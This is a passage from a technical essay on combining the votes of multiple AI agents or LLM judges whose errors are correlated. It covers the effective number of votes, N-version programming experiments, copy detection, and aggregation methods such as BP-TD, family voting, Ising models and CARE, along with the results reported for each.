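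Copying and common causes of error call for different precautions. A designer can prevent copying by collecting every report before any agent sees another's, although letting the agents discuss the question afterwards brings the problem back. Keeping agents apart doesn't prevent errors that have a common cause, because agents can make the same mistake without communicating.

In the code-review example, the three agents at 70% narrowly outweigh the single agent at 90%, by 12.7 to 9. If the three are copies of one another, together they contribute only one factor of 2.33. The single agent then outweighs them by 9 to 2.33, and the probability of a hole rises from 41% to 79%.

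Much weaker dependence also reverses the result. Suppose the three reviewers give one shared answer on a fraction c of questions and answer independently on the rest. The probability that all three are right is 0.7c + 0.343(1 − c), and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.3c + 0.027(1 − c). The ratio of the first probability to the second is 12.7 when c is zero, but only 8.9 when c is 0.05. So even if the three depend on each other for just one question in twenty, the lead agent should side with the fourth reviewer.

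### The effective number of votes

The *effective number of votes* for a group of correlated agents is the number of independent agents whose vote would be equally steady. The idea comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for people interviewed in clusters. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula for language models' votes.

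Each vote scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an agent with reliability r, the variance of this score is r(1 − r). With k independent agents of reliability r, the share that is right has variance r(1 − r)/k, which shrinks toward zero as k grows.

Now let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 for independent agents and 1 for perfect copies. Each pair of agents then adds a covariance of ρr(1 − r). Counting each pair in both orders, there are k(k − 1) of these terms, so

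variance of the share = r(1 − r) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k

Setting this equal to r(1 − r)/m and solving for m gives the number of independent agents with the same variance:

effective number of votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation ρ | 3 agents | 9 agents | 30 agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 30 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
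| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.4, going from three agents to thirty adds the equivalent of less than one independent vote. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) likewise shows that the variance never falls below r(1 − r)ρ, however many agents vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives a lower bound on the error rate in a related model where one hidden factor influences every agent.

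### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is right. The 14 advisers in an earlier example were right on 89% of easy questions and 51% of hard ones. They err independently on any given question, but over a mixture of questions their errors have a correlation of 0.17, because they all do worse on the hard half. The formula therefore gives an effective number of 4.3 voters. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates a correlated vote by an independent one with the effective number of voters, which here predicts that the majority is right 82% of the time, compared with the true figure of 76%.

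The gap can become much larger. Lowering the 51% to 49% would only reduce the effective number from 4.3 to 4.1, but a very large panel would go from being right on nearly every question to being wrong on nearly all the hard ones.

The formula also uses a single correlation for every pair, so it doesn't show when some agents form a highly correlated bloc. Suppose three agents are perfect copies of one another, a fourth is independent, and all four are equally reliable. Half of the six pairs have a correlation of 1 and half have 0, so the average is 0.5 and the formula gives 1.6 votes. That is correct for a plain vote, which counts the copied opinion three times. If the copies can be identified, counting their opinion once gives two full votes.

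Finally, the scores of 1 and 0 treat all wrong answers alike, but when a question has several options, two wrong agents reinforce each other only if they choose the same wrong option. Calculating ρ also requires knowing which answers were wrong. Using the agents' answers instead of their errors would make flawless agents look like copies, because they always agree.

### Programs that failed together

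Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with *N-version programming*, in which several programmers write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. The expected gain in safety depended on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255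 inputs. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so having taken the same classes can't fully explain them.

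Supporters of N-version programming objected that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had shown this in a controlled test, and that a group led by NASA had reached the same conclusion with 20 other programs. They also reported that faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs could cause failures on the same input. An agent therefore can't assume that the errors in two reports are independent just because the explanations behind them differ.

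Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and the average vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one per million.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It used the original specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The main shared mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs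 from different tools and in different languages made this mistake. There were 146 pairs of programs written in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Taking the majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of all possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. But one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for 218 of the 387 average failures. Voting is very good at removing isolated failures like these, but it did much less to remove the shared mistake. The trios that failed did so on an average of 416 inputs, nearly all of the 429 on which two or more programs failed together.

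### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured shared errors on a much larger scale. They compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 questions from one public leaderboard and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions from another. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. When two models both got a leaderboard question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Picking wrong options at random would give 13% on the first, where most questions have ten options, and 33% on the second, where they have four.

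Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but on the second leaderboard this added only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, adding over 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A panel made up of the best model from each company may therefore be less diverse than it appears.

Kim and colleagues' comparison with random choice probably overstates the dependence between models, because exam writers design some wrong options to be tempting. Two models could choose the same tempting option without having anything else in common. The study's measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong together, which determines the value of a vote.

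*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with similarly correlated errors could not raise that above about 2.6. The models' majority vote was right on 72% of items, but would have been right on about 94% if their errors had been independent.

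Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong far more often than independent judges would be. They agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, while nine independent judges of the same quality would be wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts.

Pairs of judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different families, with an average correlation of about 0.44 compared with 0.39. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature left the effective number almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

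The human majority may not be a correct answer on ambiguous items, so Kohli repeated the calculation on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. A separate test, in which the judges chose the better of two responses, gave 1.99 votes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The hardest questions had several features that could lead models to the same error. Some referred to a document missing from the prompt, and one depended on a court ruling too recent for the models' training data.

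| Test | Models | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI (Kohli) | 9 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI (Kohli) | 9 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation, AlphaNLI (Kohli) | 9 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better response, RewardBench (Kohli) | 9 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 15 | not given | 84.3% | 90.5% |

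A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even without correlated errors, as it was in the group of four code reviewers. But that can't explain the Colombian result, because the 15 models averaged about 75%, and a majority of 15 independent models with those accuracies would be right on more than 98% of questions. The vote was still more accurate than 11 of the 15 models. Voting is a reasonable choice for someone who has no labels to show which model is best.

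Manrique and colleagues also note that, on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and conclude that the group as a whole knows the answers. This is weak evidence, because with four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) similarly reports that in every group of models tested, some member could correct some of the best model's mistakes, but a majority vote beat the best member in only about 10% of groups of three.

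### Numerical estimates and forecasts

Mixing models is more likely to help when the answers are numbers, because an estimate that is too high can offset one that is too low, whereas two wrong votes for the same option can only reinforce each other. *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee et al., 2026) asked three models from different companies to estimate the weights of people and objects and the prices of products from photographs. In one example, two models guessed too low and the third too high, and the middle estimate was closest to the truth. Across all the tests, the median of the three models' estimates was more accurate than 68% of individual guesses. Asking the same model repeatedly at higher temperatures added little.

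Beating most guesses is a modest standard, and the study covered only 100 items of each kind. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran a much larger study, collecting about 2.5 million answers from 15 small models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They measured errors in powers of ten. On a given question, separate runs of a model had uncorrelated errors around the model's average, as one would expect. But that average was far off, and every run shared its error. Across questions, the errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so a team of 30 gave as much information as 1.1 independent agents and reduced the error by only 1.7% in the median case.

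Runs of different models had a correlation of 0.59. That is still high, partly because every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams built from just one of the five. But none of 4,928 combinations was significantly better than a team built from only the most accurate model. The models were small and answered without extended reasoning, so these figures may not apply to the strongest current models.

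*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) provides more favourable evidence. It tested 15 language models on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. A simple statistical model learned how much weight to give each language model from 160 older questions, then forecast 94 questions that were settled after all the language models' training had ended. It scored better than every individual language model. A language model's weight was more closely related to how independent its errors were than to how accurate it was, and nine of the 15 received negative weights.

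This shows that a model with unusual errors can be useful even if it is often wrong, but the improvement was small in absolute terms. Douven used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The learned weights scored 0.241 and a plain average of the models scored 0.313. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Much of the gain may have come from moving overconfident forecasts closer to 50%.

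### Shared difficulty or shared training

Agents can be wrong on the same questions because they resemble one another or because some questions are hard for anyone. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the usual measurements don't separate these explanations. Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues, and the newer paper reanalyses the same two leaderboards.

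Jo and colleagues used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. They used these estimates to predict how likely each model was to get each question right, and counted only the remaining correlation between models as dependence. Once they accounted for difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

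But the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' mistakes. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions they miss because of it look hard, and the results don't show the dependence. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing only OpenAI's models, which appeared unrelated to one another. The correlation returned as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can make any pattern of answers look independent.

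On one leaderboard, Jo and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right. On the other, which has a wider range of models, the models formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to their developers than to the subjects they were good at. The researchers take this as evidence that some of the dependence is real.

Kohli avoided the circularity by measuring an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it. Difficulty in this sense explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges, or 14% with a finer scale. This is good evidence against the idea that the models fail together only on questions people find unclear. It doesn't rule out that they fail together on questions that are easy for people but hard for language models in general.

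For an agent that has to act on the reports it already has, the cause of a shared error makes little difference. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs, saying that what matters in use is that they fail on the same input, whatever the reason. Three reviewers that miss a security hole because it is hard to see provide no more assurance than three that miss it because they learned from the same text. The cause does matter to an agent that can recognise hard questions, because it can assume that every source is less reliable on those.

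The reason the reviewers missed the same flaw matters more when the lead agent is deciding which check to add. If the reviewers share a blind spot, a model with different training may find the flaw. If the flaw is hard for every model to see, another model's opinion is unlikely to help, and the lead agent would do better to run a test.

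## Discounting agents that repeat each other's errors

If the lead agent knew that its three agreeing reviewers were copies of one another, it could count their opinion once. Usually it has to work out which agents depend on each other, either from their answers or from a record of each one's base model. It then has to decide how much to reduce the weight of those agents, so that they can't outvote better agents but it doesn't discard good evidence when they are right.

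### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than agreement alone, because accurate sources often agree anyway. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, and independent sources rarely pick the same wrong one. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turned this idea into a test. Its example adds two sources to the earlier table of database researchers. Source 4 repeats all of source 3's answers, and source 5 repeats all but one.

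| Researcher | Source 1 (all correct) | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
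| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A plain vote now gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because sources 3, 4 and 5 outvote the other two.

The test compares the probability of a pair's answers if the two sources are independent with their probability if one source copies from the other. Let ε be the probability that an independent answer is wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the probability that a copier copies a given answer instead of finding its own. The last column below uses ε = 0.2, n = 5 and c = 0.8.

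| What the pair does on a question | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Factor in favour of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the same right answer | (1 − ε)² | c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)² | 1.2 |
| Gives the same wrong answer | ε²/n | cε + (1 − c)ε²/n | 20.2 |
| Gives different answers | d, the remaining probability | (1 − c)d | 0.2 |

If the odds start even, multiplying the factors for all the questions gives the odds of copying. Sources 3 and 4 share two right answers and three wrong ones, so the odds are 1.2² × 20.2³, or about 11,900 to 1. The odds for source 5 paired with either of these two are about 2,000 to 1. Sources 1 and 2 share three right answers and differ on two questions, which gives odds of 0.07 to 1, or a probability of about 6%.

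The contrast is even greater for very accurate sources. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with lists of US state capitals. When two poor sources name the same wrong capital for New Jersey, the odds of copying rise about 49-fold. Two sources that are each 99% accurate share four correct capitals, which together raise the odds by only 4%.

Once the program has these probabilities, it counts the sources behind an answer one at a time. Each source's vote equals the probability that it found the answer independently of the sources already counted. The program calculates this by multiplying together 1 − c × (probability of copying) for each of those earlier sources. With c = 0.8, three sources that almost certainly copy from one another get 1, 0.2 and 0.04 votes, or 1.24 in total.

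The test depends on which answers are wrong, so the program has to alternate between looking for copiers and choosing answers. In the first round of the example, it treats every answer as possibly right or wrong. It puts the probability of copying at 99% for each pair among sources 3, 4 and 5, but also at 87% for sources 1 and 2, which share three answers out of five. Even so, Google leads Washington for Halevy by 1.30 votes to 1.24. In the second round, the program treats Google as right, and the probability for sources 1 and 2 falls to 18%. Google's lead widens to 1.85 against 1.25. Only the answer for Carey is still wrong, because BEA has 1.25 votes and the other two answers have one each. A version that also estimates each source's accuracy corrects this answer in the fourth round.

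Weighting by accuracy alone had scored 79% on the bookstores' author lists. Dong and colleagues reached 83% by accounting for copying alone and 87% by accounting for both copying and accuracy. They also found that the most copied stores weren't especially reliable. A vote among the ten most copied was right for only 58% of the books.

### When the copiers are the majority

If the program had started from a plain vote, it would have taken Wisconsin, BEA and Washington as right. Sources 3 and 4 would then have appeared to share five right answers, so the odds of copying between them would have fallen from 11,900 to 2.5. Sources 1 and 2 would have appeared to share two mistakes (DeWitt at Microsoft Research and Halevy at Google), so their odds of copying would have risen from 0.07 to about 20. The program would have discounted the two better sources and given the bloc more weight.

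Dong and colleagues warn about this and say the program must check for copying before it takes any vote. That worked in their example because the copiers also agreed with each other more often than the honest sources did. But in later rounds the program still identifies mistakes by comparing claims with its own current answers, so a bloc that keeps winning the vote will appear to make none.

Unconnected language models can also seem to be copying each other when they choose the same tempting wrong options. Dong and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives less weight to common mistakes.

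### BP-TD

*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) avoids the circularity by finding blocs without judging which answers are right. Its method, BP-TD, gives each agent a weight w between 0 and 1, which can be set in two ways.

- Family weights use provenance. An agent gets 1 divided by the number of agents on the same base model, so each of six agents on one model gets 1/6.
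- Agreement weights use only the answers. The program counts the other agents whose rate of agreement with this one exceeds their rate of disagreement by at least a threshold, usually 0.5, and sets w to 1/(1 + that number). On questions that both answer, a threshold of 0.5 means agreeing at least 75% of the time.

BP-TD then runs a loop much like the earlier ones, with one reliability r for each agent and K possible answers to each question.

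1. To update the answers, it gives each answer the score Σ w × log((K − 1) × r/(1 − r)), summed over the agents that chose it, and converts the scores to probabilities that add up to one. (The program averages the logarithms over its uncertainty about r.)
2. To update the reliabilities, it adds up the probabilities of the answers an agent gave and treats the sum as a fractional count of successes. The rest of the agent's answers count as failures, and the beta formula for track records turns the two counts into a new r.

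The weight w is the only important addition to the odds rule. Multiplying the logarithm of a report's factor by w raises the factor to the power w. Three perfect copies, each with a factor of 2.33 and a weight of 1/3, therefore contribute a combined factor of 2.33, which is correct. The discount is too large for agents that depend on each other only slightly. When the three code reviewers shared an answer on one question in twenty, their reports were worth a combined factor of 8.9, but family weights would still cut it to 2.33. Berti-Equille describes the weights as a heuristic correction rather than a model of how the dependence arises.

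Every agent starts with the same reliability, so the logarithm is the same for all of them in the first pass. An answer's score is then a constant times the total weight of its supporters, which makes the first pass a weighted vote, or a majority vote if every weight is 1. The reliability estimates can change an answer only from the second pass on.

### Thirteen agents on five base models

Berti-Equille tested the method with 13 agents that ran on small open models. Some had plain prompts, some had personas such as "skeptic", some looked up documents, and some took the majority answer from five of their own attempts. The largest group, six agents that used Llama 3.2, was also the least accurate, with 43% to 49% of the MMLU questions right. The four that used Qwen2.5 got 76% to 83%, and the other three, which each used a different model, got 61% to 63%.

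The other tests were SciQ (easy science questions), ARC (harder school-level reasoning questions) and TruthfulQA (questions with popular misconceptions as wrong answers). The table shows average scores over 40 random halves of each test.

| Method | MMLU | SciQ | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% | 96.9% | 65.0% | 84.7% |
| BP-TD, family weights | 71.6% | 97.6% | 58.6% | 87.9% |
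| BP-TD, agreement weights (threshold 0.5) | 71.6% | 96.9% | 61.5% | 83.2% |
| BP-TD with every weight set to 1 | 51.3% | 96.9% | 56.6% | 84.9% |
| Dawid–Skene | 50.0% | 96.9% | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| Best agent, chosen with labels | 82.3% | 97.6% | 80.1% | 90.5% |

MMLU was the only test on which BP-TD beat the majority vote by a statistically significant margin. The gain came almost entirely from the family weights. One pass with these weights scored 71.7%, slightly more than the full loop. Without them, repeating the loop lowered accuracy from 62.4% to 51.3%, because each round raised the estimated reliability of the large, weak bloc.

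Dawid–Skene failed in the same way. Its answers matched the most common answer among the six Llama agents on 98.8% of questions, and that answer was right only 47% of the time. It ranked these agents as the most reliable, so its ranking of all the agents had a correlation of −0.62 with their true ranking, compared with +0.94 for BP-TD. Berti-Equille also ran Dawid–Skene on simulated independent agents, where it beat the majority vote by 99.2% to 97.8%. Its failure on MMLU was therefore caused by the dependence between the agents rather than a fault in the program.

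At a threshold of 0.5, the agreement weights recovered the base-model families on MMLU from the answers alone. Giving each of these families one indivisible vote scored 67.2%, compared with 71.6% for BP-TD. An indivisible vote discards any disagreement within a family, whereas with fractional weights, a family of six agents that splits four to two gives two-thirds of a vote to one side and one-third to the other.

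BP-TD's accuracy depends on the threshold for grouping agents, though. When labels were used to choose the threshold, it was usually 0.7, and BP-TD reached 75.1% on MMLU. At 0.7, the strongest Qwen agent was no longer grouped with the rest of its family and kept a full vote. At 0.9, only near-identical agents were grouped, and BP-TD did worse than a majority vote.

On a larger sample of 10,000 MMLU questions, the advantage was also smaller, at about three points instead of nine. Family weights scored 70.7% and the majority vote 67.4%.

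Berti-Equille tested this circularity by adding artificial agents to the ARC data that all gave the same wrong answer. The majority vote's accuracy collapsed once the added agents outnumbered the real ones. Family weights kept accuracy at about 86% when the record showed that the added agents shared a base model. When the record didn't show this, agreement weights still reached about 72%. Weights based on shared mistakes, as in copy detection, reached only about 46%, because the program treated the added agents' answers as correct.

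### When the largest bloc is the strongest

The 13 agents suited BP-TD unusually well. To find out how much this mattered, Berti-Equille formed 713 smaller groups from them and evaluated each on all four tests, for a total of 2,852 combinations. Some groups were drawn at random, and others were chosen so that the four Qwen agents formed the largest bloc.

On MMLU, family weights beat the majority vote in 98% of random groups when the largest bloc was weaker than the best of the other families, with a median gain of 10 points. When the largest bloc was the most accurate, they did worse in 84% of random groups and 87% of chosen groups, with median losses of 3 and 5 points. The pattern was similar on ARC. The weights made little difference on SciQ, and on TruthfulQA they usually did worse than the majority vote whether the largest bloc was weak or strong. The 2,852 combinations all draw on the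 same 13 agents, so they are much less varied than 2,852 separate groups would be.

A more controlled test gave the same result for strong blocs. Berti-Equille added ten copies of the best agent to the full group and replaced 10% of each copy's answers with random wrong ones. The majority vote on MMLU rose from 61% to 81%, because the copies were usually right. With family weights, the score stayed between 71% and 72%.

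An aggregator without labels would need a way to determine which case it is in. Berti-Equille tried two clues that require no labels: how often the largest bloc agreed with the most common answer among the other agents, and how often BP-TD changed the majority's answer. Across all the tests, neither was much better than chance at separating the groups that gained from those that lost. When one group of each kind was compared using these clues, the ranking was correct 53% of the time with the first and 51% with the second.

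Comparing the agents' answers can reveal a group that tends to agree, but not whether its members agree because they know the answer or because they make the same mistake.

### One vote per family

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found the same trade-off with 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, and five of them belonged to the Qwen2.5 family. Bugaud's method takes a weighted vote within each family, then gives each family one vote, weighted by the log-odds of that family's accuracy. All these weights require labels.

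Bugaud argues that giving each family one vote should help if errors are more strongly correlated within families than between them, every family is better than chance, and the families differ in size. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about everyday images, the correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. By the formula for the effective number of votes, eight equally reliable families with a correlation of 0.53 count as about 1.7 independent voters, so much of the dependence remains after each family is merged into one vote.

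Family voting helped most on questions that Bugaud calls "misleading", where the best model is right but the ordinary weighted vote is wrong. These were 2.5% of the VQAv2 questions. Family voting got 26% of them right, while the ordinary vote by definition got none. But on the 48% of questions that were easy for both the best model and the ordinary vote, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 90.2%. Because there were so many more of these easy questions, the loss outweighed the gain, and overall accuracy fell from 86.70% to 86.57%.

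Accuracy fell more on TextVQA, which requires models to read text in images, from 85.9% to 85.3%. The three most accurate models on that test all belonged to the large Qwen2.5 family, so discounting the largest bloc again removed good votes.

A smaller discount worked better. Bugaud divided each model's weight by its family's size raised to the power 0.4 and multiplied it by the accuracy of the family's best member. Five equally weighted models from one family then count as about 2.6 votes, rather than 5 or 1, before the accuracy adjustment. This beat the ordinary weighted vote on all three tests, but only by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. A classifier trained on labelled questions to choose among the proposed answers gained more, 0.6 to 2.5 points.

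### Rules that depend on pairs of votes

BP-TD and family voting reduce some votes and then add them up. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, ask when adding up votes is the right form of rule at all. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. For a yes-or-no question, let J be 1 if a judge votes yes and 0 if it votes no. The probability of a pattern of votes, given the true answer, is proportional to

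exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

The first sum runs over the judges, and hⱼ describes how strongly judge j leans toward yes. The second runs over pairs of judges, and Wⱼₖ describes how strongly judges j and k tend to vote yes together. The leanings h depend on the true answer, and the pair terms W may also depend on it.

An agent weighs the votes by dividing the probability of their pattern if the answer is yes by its probability if the answer is no. If W is the same in both cases, the pair terms cancel and the best rule is still a weighted vote, but its weights differ from those of the odds rule. Suppose two reviewers are each right 70% of the time, both right on 60% of questions and both wrong on 20%. When they agree, the odds are 3 to 1 that they are right, so each report multiplies the odds by √3, or 1.73, instead of the odds rule's 2.33.

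If W depends on the true answer, the pair terms don't cancel, and what one vote indicates about the answer depends on the other votes. Suppose two reviewers each independently flag 80% of real security holes. They also each flag 10% of safe changes, but mostly the same ones.

| Reports | Probability if there is a hole | Probability if the change is safe | Factor in favour of a hole |
|---|---|---|---|
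| Both flag the change | 64% | 9% | 7.1 |
| Only the first flags it | 16% | 1% | 16 |
| Only the second flags it | 16% | 1% | 16 |
| Neither flags it | 4% | 89% | 0.04 |

One flag is stronger evidence of a hole than two, because false alarms usually come from both reviewers at once. If one change in ten contains a hole, the probability of a hole is 64% after one flag and 44% after two. No weighted vote can reproduce this, because if a flag from either reviewer is enough to change the answer from "safe" to "hole", a second flag can't change it back.

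Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that assuming independence in such cases can cause errors that adding judges doesn't fix. In their starkest example, each judge votes yes half the time, whatever the truth. The votes split about evenly when the true answer is no, but when it is yes, a large majority votes the same way, and that majority is equally likely to vote yes or no. A rule that assumes independence gets no information from these votes, so it always picks the answer that was more probable beforehand, however many judges there are. A rule that uses the size of the majority and ignores its direction becomes almost perfect as the number of judges grows.

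A second theorem shows a similar gap when each judge is better than chance. If the true answer is yes, most judges usually vote yes, but on a fixed share of these questions they err together and a large majority votes no. The rule that assumes independence gets all of those questions wrong, even with unlimited judges and the exact reliability of each. The best rule treats the unusually large no majority as a sign of yes.

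This separation between the two rules proves that accurate reliabilities and more judges can't always make up for ignoring dependence, but it doesn't show that language models vote this way. The best rule in the proof also requires the pattern of dependence in advance, while a real aggregator has to learn it.

If the model has separate pair terms for each true answer, learning it without labels or further assumptions takes at least five judges, compared with three for the independent Dawid–Skene model. Four judges produce only 15 independent frequencies for 21 unknowns, while five produce 31 for 31 unknowns. Even five may not be enough, since having as many frequencies as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

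Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the models without labels to the votes of six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same pair terms | Ising, pair terms depend on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

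Correcting the weights of an ordinary vote produced most of the improvement on the first two tasks, and letting the pair terms vary with the truth added two points. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned the programs' settings by hand for the best performance. The comparison also leaves out the best single judge, which was hard to beat in most of the other experiments.

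Unlike giving each model family one vote, the Ising approach doesn't require a record of base models, and it can detect links between models from different companies. It can also detect when two models in the same family are only weakly dependent. However, it needs many unlabelled questions, between 1,000 and 3,000 in these tests, and has many more ways to fit the data wrongly.

### CARE

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the causes of dependence instead of links between pairs of judges. If several judges favor long answers, length affects all their scores regardless of quality. CARE treats each score as a mixture of the answer's true quality and a few such hidden influences, and tries to separate them without labels.

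One version, CARE-SVD, measures how closely each pair of judges' scores remains related after accounting for the other judges. It splits these relations into direct links between particular judges and a few broad factors that affect many judges, and treats the strongest factor as quality. Another version, CARE-Tensor, suits yes-or-no judgements and choices between two answers. It sorts the judges into three roughly independent groups and uses how all three vary together to identify the hidden factors.

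Most of the risk in CARE-SVD comes from taking the strongest factor as quality. If the judges' shared preference for long answers is stronger than their ability to recognise good ones, CARE-SVD will measure length instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of answers rated by people when this seems likely.

The tests of CARE used between 11 and 20 small models as judges. On six datasets with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD reduced the average error by between 6% and 27% compared with a majority vote. On six datasets with two possible answers, CARE-Tensor, another version of the same idea, always beat the majority vote, but CARE-SVD did worse than the vote on three. On one of those three, where the task was to pick which of two forum replies people preferred, CARE-SVD scored 54.3%, the majority vote 62.6% and CARE-Tensor 69.5%.

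Berti-Equille ran CARE-SVD on the 13 agents. It scored 58.0% on MMLU, below the majority vote's 62.4%, but 68.3% on TruthfulQA, the highest of any aggregator on that benchmark. The low MMLU score would be expected if the strongest shared pattern was the Llama agents' agreement with one another. The test isn't decisive, because Berti-Equille had to turn each multiple-choice option into a separate yes-or-no item and adjust the published program to handle agents that gave identical answers.

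### What twenty labels are worth

For the 13 agents, using a few labels to choose a single agent worked better than any of these corrections. Berti-Equille drew a small number of labelled questions at random, picked the agent that answered the most correctly, and used that agent alone for the rest. On MMLU, this method overtook BP-TD with family weights after five labels. With 20 labels, the chosen agent scored 80.5% on average, compared with 71.1% for BP-TD, and beat every aggregator in the study. On ARC, the method needed 20 labels to overtake BP-TD.

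Using the same labels to improve BP-TD worked much less well. Choosing the agreement threshold with ten labels gave 66.9% accuracy on MMLU, worse than the 71.3% from an automatic rule that used no labels. This tuning needed about 40 labels to help. Fixing the labelled questions at their correct answers and letting the loop run on the rest changed MMLU accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

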